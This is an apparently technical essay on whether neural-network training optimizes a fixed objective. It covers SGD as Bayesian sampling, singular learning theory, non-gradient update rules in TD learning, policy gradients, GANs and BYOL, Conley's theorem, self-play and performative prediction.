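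Several theoretical papers find benefits from noise of this kind. Damian, Ma and Lee prove that SGD with label noise prefers flat global minima. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) cites this proof and related work by Blanc and others as showing that noise can improve performance on new data in certain settings where a model has more parameters than it needs. The two-layer example can't show this benefit because its solutions all make the same predictions.

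### Comparing trained networks with random ones

The Bayesian reading can also apply to many runs from different starting points, rather than to one run that hovers around a minimum. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this version in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. Their prior is the distribution of functions produced by randomly initializing a network's parameters. Their posterior keeps only the random networks that get every training example right. If two functions fit the training data, but one comes up in a thousandth of random networks and the other in a millionth, the first is a thousand times as likely under the posterior, even though the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

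In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. They repeated the training up to a million times from random starts, stopping each run after the first pass through the images that ended with no training errors. They identified the function each run had learned by its answers on 100 test images, for which there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. They couldn't sample the posterior by generating random networks and keeping those that fit the training data, because hardly any would, so they used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

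The two distributions were very similar. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each. The 913 functions found by both methods accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The team found similar agreement with Adam and other optimizers, with convolutional networks on images of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews. Adding a layer type that helps with images raised the probability of the most accurate function under both SGD-style training and random sampling.

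"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" concludes that the architecture, not SGD, is the main reason trained networks do well on new data, and that the choice of optimizer and batch size has a second-order effect. The experiments support this for small two-class problems. They are less informative about rare functions, which would take too many training runs to find, and about functions that agree on the 100 test images but differ elsewhere. A second-order effect can also matter in practice. SGD made about 17% more errors than the posterior here, a bigger gap than many that developers care about.

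In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks without using gradients. Their "guess and check" method draws every parameter at random between −1 and 1, and repeats this until a network classifies the training data perfectly. They used LeNet, an image classifier with over 10,000 parameters, to tell apart two classes of images. LeNet could fit the training data while getting all 10,000 test images wrong, yet the guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained with SGD.

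Chiang and colleagues used only 2 to 32 training images because guessing soon becomes impractical with more. If each guess had an even chance of classifying each image correctly, it would take about four billion guesses to fit 32 images. They also compared only networks with similar losses, after rescaling the weights of each layer. Without this matching, SGD would do much better than guessing, since most guessed networks that fit the data have a higher loss. The results suggest that SGD has little advantage at a given loss. But the loss still helps predict which network is better, since lower-loss networks did better on the test images even when all of them classified the training data perfectly.

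*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes these results mainly to how the architecture maps parameters to functions. The results hold when squared loss replaces cross-entropy, but not when the network is replaced with an architecture designed to have no bias toward simple functions.

Theoretical results are mixed on whether this carries over to larger networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a 2025 study of matrix factorization, proves that guess and check gets worse and falls behind gradient descent as the model gets wider, but improves as the model gets deeper.

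*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) is more favorable to random sampling. It studies a learner that picks uniformly at random from all the networks of a given size that fit the data, with weights limited to a fixed range. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, and the learner uses a large one of width W and depth D. The large network can compute the small network's function in many ways, including small variations in the weights, and together these take up far more volume of weight space than the networks that fit the training data but predict badly. The error on new data is therefore roughly proportional to wdWD/n, where n is the number of examples. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, compared with about nine million weights in the large network.

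Their results also allow some wrong labels, but if a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the error bound is about Wε. For a network of width 1,000, the bound guarantees nothing unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. Random sampling can't be run on a real problem, so Madhow and Wang present it as a way to isolate what the architecture contributes.

If these findings hold at scale, the loss mostly determines which functions are candidates, while the architecture and the random starting point determine how likely each one is. This differs from sampling around a minimum because neither result depends on a run reaching a stationary distribution. Mingard and colleagues stopped each run once it fit the training data, and guess and check has no gradient noise.

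### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies how the posterior divides probability among regions when many parameter settings fit the data. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, argues against the common explanation that gradient descent does well on new data simply because it settles in broad, flat basins.

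According to the theory, the posterior weight of the region around a minimum with loss L₀ behaves roughly like

exp(−N L₀) × N^(−λ)

The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as the maximum allowed loss falls. It is half the number of parameters at a bowl-shaped minimum, but it can be much smaller at minima with flat or degenerate directions, which are common in neural networks.

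The effect of λ depends on the amount of data. Suppose one minimum has the loss 0.005w² around it, so λ = ½, and another has w⁴, so λ = ¼. Both have a loss of zero at the bottom. Integrating exp(−N L) around each gives their shares of the posterior:

| Examples N | Share near the 0.005w² minimum | Share near the w⁴ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 30% | 70% |

The first basin is wider at the scale that matters with a thousand examples, and the second is wider at the finer scale that matters with a million. No single measure of breadth determines which basin has more posterior probability. But these results describe the posterior, so they apply to a trained network only to the extent that training resembles posterior sampling.

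### Training without repeated data

Much of the evidence that gradient noise improves solutions comes from training that passes over the same data many times, but large language models are trained on most of their pretraining text only once. Vyas and colleagues compared the two kinds of training for an image classifier on five million synthetic images, another on ImageNet, and a language model with 124 million parameters on web text. ImageNet has too few images for a single pass, so they imitated fresh data by using only ten passes and randomly altering the images. They varied the batch size and measured progress per gradient step, so that small batches got no advantage from needing less computation.

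When models were trained repeatedly on small subsets of the web text, such as 100 million tokens, runs with small batches eventually reached a lower test loss than runs with large ones. With fresh data, the large-batch runs had lower loss at every step, and the only benefit of small batches was that each step took less compute.

Noise could still have led training to a different kind of solution, even if not a better one. To test this, Vyas and colleagues started training a language model with batches of 64 sequences and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps. The loss quickly dropped and then followed, with a delay, nearly the same curve as a run that had used 512 throughout. They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to different answers. After the switch, the model differed from a low-noise model no more than two low-noise models with different random starts differed from each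 other. The researchers conclude that SGD on fresh data takes noisy steps along the path that gradient descent would follow, which they call the "golden path".

This result is not obvious, even though fresh data leave no gap between training loss and test loss. Weight decay still improved results in their single-pass runs, so fresh data don't make every form of regularization pointless. The experiments used models that were small by current standards, and similar predictions on ordinary text don't guarantee similar behavior on unusual inputs. The parameters did not converge to the same place, and the tests leave open the effects of the learning rate and the choice of optimizer. Cai and colleagues found that small batches can keep language models away from the edge of stability, which suggests that noise affects the local shape of the loss even where it makes little difference to predictions.

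There is therefore little reason to treat gradient noise as part of the actual objective in single-pass pretraining. It may matter more in later stages that repeat their data, such as the long-context recipe, which makes two passes.

### Whether inference is an alternative to optimization

Calling training inference doesn't get rid of an objective. Over all possible distributions q, the posterior with a flat prior is the one that minimizes

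N × (average loss under q) − (entropy of q)

Variational inference minimizes this kind of quantity over a limited family of distributions, such as bell curves. It is therefore a form of optimization over distributions rather than individual parameter settings.

The two kinds of optimization can favor very different outcomes. Suppose there are eleven parameter settings, one with a loss of 0 and ten with a loss of 0.1. Minimizing the loss picks the first. The probability distribution that minimizes the average loss minus 0.1 times the entropy gives the first setting a probability of only 21%, because there are ten slightly worse ones. A run that ends at a loss of 0.1 is therefore a typical sample from that distribution, even though it failed to minimize the loss.

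The 0.1 in this example is a temperature, which isn't part of the loss formula. In SGD, the temperature comes from the learning rate and batch size, so a learning-rate schedule changes this objective too. As the learning rate goes to zero, the entropy term disappears. The entropy of a continuous distribution also depends on the coordinates, so reparameterizing the model can change which distributions have high entropy.

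The entropy-adjusted quantity that falls during training describes a large collection of imagined runs. A single run has only one parameter setting at a time, so it doesn't lower this quantity directly. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, each run lowered its loss until it fit the data, and the resemblance to a posterior appeared only across many runs. Optimization can therefore describe what each run does, while inference describes how the results are distributed. Testing the inference description directly requires training the same model many times, which is feasible for a small digit classifier but far too expensive for a large language model.

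## Update rules that descend no function

Some widely used training rules move the parameters in a direction that isn't the gradient of any function, so training with them isn't gradient descent on any loss, stated or hidden. Training at the edge of stability or with noisy batches is different, because the code still computes the gradient of a loss, and that loss would fall if the steps were small enough and the noise were removed.

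### A test for a hidden potential

Let v(w) be the update direction at parameters w, so that with very small steps the parameters follow dw/dt = v(w). A potential for v is a function whose negative gradient equals v at every point. An update rule that has a potential is gradient descent on that potential, even if nobody has written the function down.

The symmetry test that ruled out an exact modified loss for gradient descent works for any smooth update rule. Suppose the update v is the negative gradient of a function Φ. The derivative of v's first entry with respect to w₂ then equals the derivative of its second entry with respect to w₁, because the order of differentiation doesn't affect Φ's second derivatives. The same holds for every pair of entries, so the matrix of v's first derivatives must be symmetric. If the matrix is not symmetric at some point, v is not the negative gradient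 of any function around that point. If it is symmetric everywhere in parameter space, such a Φ exists. The test assumes Euclidean distance between parameter settings; under another metric, some rules that fail it count as steepest descent.

A rule without a potential may still have a Lyapunov function, which only has to fall along every path. But if a path returns to its starting point, no function can fall all the way along it, because the function would have to end up below its own starting value. Three rules for two parameters show the possibilities:

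| Update direction at (x, y) | Matrix of first derivatives | Path | Function that falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−x, −y) | rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | straight to the origin | ½(x² + y²), a potential |
| (−y − 0.2x, x − 0.2y) | rows (−0.2, −1) and (1, −0.2) | spirals in to the origin | x² + y², which is only a Lyapunov function |
| (−y, x) | rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) | circles the origin forever | none |

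The circling rule comes from a game between two players who share the function f = xy. One player controls x and lowers f, so x changes at the rate −y. The other controls y and raises f, so y changes at the rate x. The squared radius x² + y² changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the distance from the origin stays constant. Each player follows the gradient of a function, but no single function's gradient gives both updates. The same is true of any game where one player lowers a function that the other raises, if one player's gradient depends on the other's parameters. The second derivative that links them then enters the matrix once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the symmetry test fails.

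With steps of finite size, the players don't stay on the circle. If both move at once with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the squared radius by 1.01, so the radius grows about 1.64 times in 100 steps. A thousand steps of size 0.01 cover the same total time but increase the radius by only about 5%. If the second player instead responds to the first player's new position, the points at step size 0.1 stay on an ellipse along which x² − 0.1xy + y² is constant. At that step size, the inward pull of 0.2 used in the table overcomes the outward drift from simultaneous moves, but a pull below about 0.05 is too weak.

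The outward spiral never returns to its start, so some function can fall at every step, and −(x² + y²) does. Minimizing it would mean moving as far from the origin as possible, which neither player is trying to do. The outward movement is a side effect of the step size. A Lyapunov function alone is therefore weak evidence of an objective.

*A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* (McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux) gives the more familiar example of a particle that moves over a landscape with friction. The particle's total energy never rises, so it is a Lyapunov function, but the motion isn't, in general, the gradient of any function. Gradient descent with momentum behaves like this particle when the steps are small, with the loss as the height of the landscape. The parameters can keep moving uphill for a while, so the loss can rise even as the loss plus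 the kinetic energy falls.

### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning often involves estimating the value of a state, which is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on. Rewards further in the future usually count for less: a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates the estimate after every move. If the agent goes from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the simplest version, TD(0), changes the parameters by

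α (r + γV(s′) − V(s)) ∇V(s)

where α is the learning rate and V is the current estimate. The target r + γV(s′) contains the model's own estimate of the next state's value, which practitioners call bootstrapping. That estimate also depends on the parameters, but the update treats it as a fixed number and leaves out its gradient. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) describes each update as a gradient step on a squared error whose target is frozen at the current estimate. Each step therefore has a loss of its own, and the next step has a different one.

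These steps don't add up to descent on any fixed function, a point that goes back to work by Barnard in 1993. A small example shows why. Suppose an agent goes around three states, from A to B to C and back to A, with no rewards and γ = 0.9. The true value of every state is zero. With one parameter per state and time rescaled, the average updates are

- dV_A/dt = 0.9V_B − V_A
- dV_B/dt = 0.9V_C − V_B
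- dV_C/dt = 0.9V_A − V_C

Raising V_B increases the update to V_A, but raising V_A has no effect on the update to V_B. The matrix of partial derivatives of the updates therefore isn't symmetric, so the updates are not the gradient of any function.

The estimates still converge to zero from any starting point. Let Q be the sum of their squares, V_A² + V_B² + V_C². Q changes at the rate 2 × (0.9(V_A V_B + V_B V_C + V_C V_A) − Q). The three products never add up to more than Q, so Q falls at a rate of at least 0.2Q and approaches zero.

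If the agent were equally likely to go either way around, the update to V_A would be 0.45V_B + 0.45V_C − V_A. The updates would then follow the negative gradient of

½ (Q − 0.9(V_A V_B + V_B V_C + V_C V_A))

Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019) state in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* that the average TD(0) update is gradient descent if the environment is reversible, meaning that in the long run the agent moves from any state to any other as often as it moves back. Otherwise, the update isn't the gradient of any objective.

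Going one way around adds 0.45(V_B − V_C) to V_A's update and similar terms to the other two. Together these terms rotate the estimates around the true values without bringing them closer or pushing them away. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) finds a quadratic like the one above for every linear case of TD(0), and concludes that the method is, on average, "attempting to minimize" it. This is a reasonable description of where training ends, but other functions describe it equally well. In the example, both Q and the quadratic fall along every path, but they rank estimates differently. Estimates of (1, 1, 1) have a Q of 3 and a quadratic of 0.15, while estimates of (1, −1, 0) have a Q of 2 and a quadratic of 1.45. The update rule gives no reason to call either function the real objective.

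The guarantees depend on the model. If the value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the agent learns from states in proportion to how often it visits them, TD(0) converges to a single estimate, which generally isn't the most accurate one the features allow. Brandfonbrener and Bruna quote a bound on its error of 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error possible with those features. The error is therefore at most 10 times the smallest possible when γ = 0.9, and at most 100 times when γ = 0.99.

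With nonlinear models, TD(0) can diverge. Brandfonbrener and Bruna discuss a known example with three states and no rewards, in which the model can represent only value estimates that lie on a spiral. The correct values are all zero, but the rotating part of the update moves the estimates outward along the spiral forever. The model has a single parameter, and any continuous update rule for one parameter descends some function, which can be found by integrating the rule. Training therefore descends a function here, though one unrelated to the accuracy of the value estimates.

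Brandfonbrener and Bruna also prove that nonlinear TD(0) converges to the true values if the environment is close enough to reversible relative to how unevenly the model responds to updates in different directions. They do so by showing that a weighted squared error always falls. The condition requires at least as many parameters as states, which is unrealistic for large problems. For a broad class of models that includes ReLU networks, they prove only that the estimates keep returning to the neighborhood of a bounded region, but may not settle there.

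### Policy gradients with a missing discount

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust an agent's action probabilities to increase its expected reward. With discounting, the true gradient discounts the rewards that follow each action and also multiplies the whole contribution of the action at time t by γᵗ. Most implementations leave out the γᵗ factor.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Their counterexample has two decisions. With probability p₁, the agent chooses to continue to a second state, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state, it chooses an action worth a reward of 1 with probability p₂. A separate parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, controls each probability. If p₁′ and p₂′ are the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to their parameters, the updates are

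| | Update to θ₁ | Update to θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True discounted gradient | γ p₁′ p₂ | γ p₁ p₂′ |
| Without the outer discount | γ p₁′ p₂ | p₁ p₂′ |

Without the outer discount, the derivative of the update's first entry with respect to θ₂ is γp₁′p₂′, and the derivative of its second entry with respect to θ₁ is p₁′p₂′. These are equal only if γ = 1.

In this case, the lack of a potential does little harm. The rule is the same as gradient ascent on the undiscounted return, p₁p₂, with a slightly smaller learning rate for θ₁. Both the discounted and undiscounted returns rise along the flow, so their negatives are Lyapunov functions. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) similarly treats the general update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return.

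Another example from Nota and Thomas shows that the bias can be disastrous. An agent has one parameter, which sets its probability p of choosing action 1 in every state. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns −1. In the second, action 1 earns −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 and leads to −100. Let γ = 0, so that only the first reward counts toward the discounted return. Action 1 gives the higher return, whether discounted or undiscounted.

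The true gradient for γ = 0 depends only on the first state, and following it makes action 1 more likely. The update without the outer discount weights both states equally. In the second state, it depends only on the immediate reward and makes action 2 more likely. The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), for a total of −2p(1 − p). The agent learns to choose action 2 every time, which gives the worst possible return both with discounting (−1) and without it (−99).

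Because this agent has only one parameter, its update is a gradient. The update is minus the gradient of the discounted return, 2p − 1, so training decreases the quantity it is supposed to increase. Developers therefore can't tell whether an update improves the stated objective by checking whether it is a gradient. The rule in the two-decision example improves the stated objective although it has no potential, while the rule here has a potential and makes the stated objective as bad as it can be.

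Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight algorithms omit the outer discount, but only one paper points this out, and two make false claims about which gradient the method follows. The theorem doesn't cover every one of these algorithms in full, since some reuse old data or add terms that reward randomness. It also allows for special cases, such as when every episode lasts one step, so the outer discount is always 1 and omitting it changes nothing. Nota and Thomas note that these methods work well in practice and call the reason an open question.

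### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks: a generator that produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator trained to distinguish them from real data. In the basic version, training updates the generator to lower a shared function and the discriminator to raise it, as in the xy game.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a minimal case, the Dirac-GAN. The real data consist of a single point, 0. The generator always produces the number θ, and the discriminator gives any number x the score ψx. The shared function is f(ψθ) plus a constant, where f depends on the type of GAN. With f(t) = t, this is the xy game.

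For the other choices of f that Mescheder and colleagues consider, the flow follows the same circles at varying speeds, so θ² + ψ² stays constant. The discriminator's slope gets steeper as the generator approaches the correct answer, 0, and is steepest when the generator arrives, so it pushes the generator past 0. If both networks update at once, the distance from the solution grows at every step for any learning rate. If the networks take turns, Mescheder and colleagues observe stable cycles. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) finds the same circling with a newer GAN loss when training uses no regularization.

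A penalty on the discriminator's slope fixes the problem. Adding (c/2)ψ² to what the discriminator minimizes makes θ² + ψ² change at the rate −2cψ², so it never rises. The penalty acts like friction on a pendulum. The update rule is still not the gradient of any function, but Mescheder and colleagues prove that it converges from starting points near the equilibrium if the learning rate is small enough. They extend the result to general GANs, assuming among other things that some setting of the generator reproduces the data exactly.

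The circling result doesn't apply to every GAN without a penalty. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved local convergence when the real and generated data are both spread over the whole space rather than confined to a thin surface within it. Mescheder and colleagues argue that natural images probably lie on such a surface, which would make the Dirac-GAN the more realistic guide. This is consistent with their experiments on image GANs, where training quickly collapsed to a narrow range of outputs without the penalty but was stable with it.

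### Conley's theorem

A theorem that Charles Conley published in 1978 gives a general answer to whether some function still falls during training when the symmetry test rules out a potential. *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026) states that every continuous flow on a compact space (for parameters, a closed and bounded region) has a continuous function that is constant along paths in the flow's chain recurrent set and falls strictly along all other paths.

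A point is chain recurrent if one can return to it by following the flow and occasionally jumping, however small the jumps must be and however long one must follow the flow between them. Points on a closed loop qualify without any jumps. *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (Franks, 2017) proves a version for processes that move in discrete steps, provided that each step is continuous and reversible.

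The theorem implies that training always lowers some function outside the recurrent set. This is true of every flow that meets the theorem's conditions, whether or not anyone designed it to achieve anything. Finding such a function is therefore no evidence that a particular update rule has a hidden objective. The same goes for the entropy-adjusted quantity that SGD lowers.

The theorem does not guarantee that Conley's function decreases on the recurrent set. In the xy game on a disc, tiny jumps can carry a point from any circle to any other, so the whole disc is recurrent and the function has the same value everywhere. Conley's function can also be constant where another function would decrease. Bernardi and colleagues describe a flow that goes one way around a circle but stops on one arc. Small jumps carry a point across that arc, so the whole circle is chain recurrent, yet some functions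 decrease along the flow everywhere outside the arc.

Conley's function need not have a gradient, even where it falls. *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* (2021) points out that Conley's theorem guarantees only a continuous function. Constructing it also requires knowing where the paths end. For each attractor (a set that draws in everything near it), the proof builds a function that is 0 on the attractor, 1 on the points whose paths never approach it, and falls along the paths in between. It then adds these functions together, giving each one a third of the weight of the one before.

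The result can rank final solutions arbitrarily. For example, under the rule dx/dt = x − x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, paths that start above 0 go to 1, and paths that start below 0 go to −1. The potential for this rule, ¼x⁴ − ½x², has the same value at both end points. Conley's function must give them different values, and in Franks's construction, which one gets the lower value depends on which attractor is listed first. A ranking that depends on the order of a list can't explain why training favors one solution over another.

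## Losses that change as the model changes

Many training runs produce their own data, opponents or targets, which change as the model changes. In some of these runs, only the data change and the objective function stays fixed. In others, the function itself depends on the current model, or developers replace it between stages of training.

### Changing data, fixed function

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it learns from. Suppose it answers a question correctly with probability p and earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. When p is 0.1, nine in ten of its training samples are wrong, and when p is 0.9, nine in ten are right. The expected reward is simply p throughout. More generally, if π_w(y) is the probability of answer y under parameters w, and R(y) is the reward for that answer, the expected reward is

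J(w) = sum over all answers y of π_w(y) R(y)

J has one value for each setting of the parameters w, whatever answers the model gave earlier in training. The parameters appear only in the probabilities, so the gradient of J measures how changing them would change the data. Policy-gradient methods estimate this gradient from the current model's own answers, as *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes.

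J stays fixed only if the questions and rewards don't depend on w. In one stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, the code skips a question if the current model's answers to it earn an average reward of zero or above 0.8. If the filter used each question's exact success rate p, plain policy-gradient steps would raise the sum of min(p, 0.8) over the questions. This sum is also a fixed function, but it doesn't increase when the success rate on a question rises from 80% to 100%.

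Adversarial training has a fixed objective too. Developers use it to make models robust, by training them on inputs altered to raise the loss as much as possible within set limits. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by w, the correct answer is always 2, and x can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The loss is ½(wx − 2)². At w = 1 the worst input is 0.5, and at w = 3 it is 1.5, so the training data change with the model. But each w has only one worst-case loss:

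M(w) = the maximum of ½(wx − 2)² over all allowed x

This function has its minimum at w = 2, where it equals 0.5.

A training step finds the worst input for the current w, holds it fixed and follows the gradient of the loss. At w = 1 the error is −1.5 and the input is 0.5, so the gradient is −0.75, which is also the slope of M there. The two match because a small change in w either leaves the worst input unchanged or replaces it with one that has almost the same loss. The general result is called Danskin's theorem. The match fails only at ties, such as w = 2, where both ends of the range give the same, highest loss and M has a corner. With large networks, developers can find only approximately worst inputs, so the steps follow M approximately.

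GAN training is also a minimax problem, but it updates the discriminator gradually instead of fully optimizing it at each step. If the second player in the xy game always gave the best reply between −1 and 1, the first player would be doing gradient descent on |x| and would reach 0 instead of circling it.

### Self-play

In self-play, a model trains by playing against itself. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, analyze games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They write φ(v, w) for the payoff to an agent with parameters v against one with parameters w, so φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). Each update raises the model's payoff against a copy of itself frozen at the current parameters, and the next update uses a new copy. The model's average score in the games it plays can't rise, because any agent's payoff against itself is zero.

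These steps add up to progress if the game is transitive, meaning that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) for some rating f. Beating the previous version then requires a higher rating, so self-play increases the fixed function f even though the opponent keeps changing.

Rock-paper-scissors has no such rating. If the first version of a model always plays rock, the second can beat it by always playing paper, the third can beat the second with scissors, and the fourth can beat the third with rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is the same as the first. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if every agent's payoffs average to zero over all opponents. In their simplest continuous example, agents are points in a disc, and the payoff to v against w is φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. When an agent at v trains against a frozen copy of itself, its gradient is (v₂, −v₁), so with very small steps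 it circles the center forever, as in the xy game.

They prove that every game of this type is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) shows how to find the two parts: an agent's rating is its average payoff against the whole population, and whatever the ratings don't explain is cyclic. For example, suppose paper beats rock by 1, scissors beats paper by 1, and rock beats scissors by 4:

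| | Average payoff, counting a tie with itself | Share in the unbeatable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1/6 |
| Paper | 0 | 2/3 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1/6 |

In a version of rock-paper-scissors where wins have different values, a model that moves from rock to paper to scissors beats its previous move at each step, while its rating falls from 1 to −1. The rating isn't an obvious replacement objective either. Rock has the highest rating, but a player who wants to avoid losing on average should mix the three moves and mostly play paper. Ratings also depend on who is in the population. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where every win is worth 1, all three moves have a rating of 0. Adding a second copy of scissors raises rock to 0.25 and lowers paper to −0.25, without changing any move. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that there is "no longer a clear objective" for a single agent in such games,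 and propose methods that improve a population of agents instead.

Keeping old opponents is a simpler way to reduce cycling. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), language models write programs that fight each other in the game Core War. When each new program faced the last ten winners instead of only the latest, rock-paper-scissors triples fell by 77%. But the function that scores a new program then depends on the history of the run as well as on the latest winner.

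Self-play can teach useful skills even if it has no fixed objective. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. After 400 steps, the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks had risen from 34.0% to 44.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 39.5% to 49.6% for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. Training the smaller model to imitate 25,000 expert game records raised its score only to 39.7%. Self-play on poker alone raised it to 43.4%, most of the gain from all three games.

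Liu and colleagues also found that training against fixed opponents failed, while self-play kept improving the model. But training never used the benchmark scores to update the model, so the gains in reasoning were a by-product of training on games. Those gains don't show that each version played better than all the earlier ones.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change their own future data in this way. It defines a model's performative risk as its loss on the data that the model would cause. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it causes would leave it unchanged.

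One of their examples is a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If developers repeatedly collect new data and refit the model with squared loss, each round gives

θ_new = 0.2 + 0.2 θ_old

The parameter starts at 0, moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and converges to 0.25, which is μ/(1 − ε). The performative risk, ¼ − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², is lowest at θ = 1/3, which is μ/(1 − 2ε).

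| | Stable model, θ = 0.25 | Optimal model, θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual chance of heads when X = 1 | 75% | 76.7% |
| Expected squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The stable model's predictions are correct. The optimal model is overconfident, but it has a lower loss because its more extreme predictions make the coin more predictable. Retraining doesn't find the optimal model because each round fits the existing data without accounting for how the new model will change them. Temporal-difference learning similarly leaves out the gradient of its own target. Policy-gradient methods do account for how the parameters affect the data.

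Retraining in this example descends a fixed function, 0.4θ² − 0.2θ, but that function doesn't measure the model's loss on any data. With more parameters, retraining may not descend any fixed function.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the optimal one, but in general the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops methods that lower the performative risk directly. Whether developers should want the stable model or the optimal one is partly an ethical question. Perdomo and colleagues mention recommendations that shape people's preferences, and a recommender that minimized performative risk could lower its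 loss by making its users more predictable.

### Copied target networks

Self-supervised methods train image networks without labels. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced one called BYOL. It makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it and changing its colors. An "online" network receives one version and has to predict a second, "target" network's output for the other. The target network is a slowly updated copy of the online one. After each step, its parameters ξ move slightly toward the online network's parameters θ:

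ξ_new = τξ + (1 − τ)θ

where τ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training.

The computed loss is the mismatch between the prediction and the target. It would reach its minimum of zero if both networks gave every image the same output. Such a "collapsed" network is useless, but Grill and colleagues never saw BYOL converge to one. A simple classifier trained on the finished network's outputs reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

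The idea for BYOL came from an experiment with a fixed target. A classifier built on an untrained network's outputs reached only 1.4% accuracy, but one built on a second network trained to predict those outputs reached 18.8%. BYOL in effect repeats this improvement with a target that gets better during training.

Grill and colleagues hypothesize that the two networks' joint updates aren't gradient descent on any loss. The symmetry test confirms this for small steps of plain gradient descent. The online network ends in a predictor, which the target network lacks. Changing the target network affects the predictor's update, because the predictor learns to match the target's outputs, but changing the predictor has no direct effect on the target network's update. The matrix of derivatives is therefore not symmetric.

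This departure from gradient descent is important to the method's success. During each step, the code treats the target's output as a constant, which programmers call a stop-gradient. *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021) proves for a simplified linear version that removing the stop-gradient, which makes training follow the gradient of the computed loss more closely, causes the network's weights to shrink to zero under certain conditions. Grill and colleagues suggest that BYOL avoids collapse because, as long as the predictor is close to optimal, the online network can't lower its error by discarding information about the image.

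*LeJEPA* (2025) uses neither a copied network nor a stop-gradient, and prevents collapse with a term in the loss instead. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 77.1% with a network of 0.3 billion parameters and 78.5% with one of 0.6 billion. BYOL's best network reached 79.6%. The architectures differ too much to rank the methods by these numbers, but these results show that training of this kind can work well with an ordinary fixed loss.

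### Training in stages

Developers of language models also change the loss deliberately. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the training of Super, a model with 120 billion parameters that started as a copy of the company's previous one. Apart from the training of a component that speeds up text generation, the main stages were:

| Stage | What the updates favored |
|---|---|
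| Distillation, 1 trillion tokens | Matching a larger model's token probabilities |
| Indian languages, 100 billion tokens | Predicting text, a tenth of it from Indian-language data |
| Long documents, 35 billion tokens | Predicting text in contexts of up to a million tokens |
| Software engineering, 65.4 billion tokens | Predicting code, bug reports and records of AI agents at work |
| Long-document recovery, 9 billion tokens | The same as in the long-document stage |
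| Fine-tuning, in two parts | Imitating worked answers, some of them about images and video |
| Reinforcement learning, 120 steps | High scores from automatic checks and reward models |
| Distillation from specialists, 70 steps | Matching several specialist models on Super's own answers |

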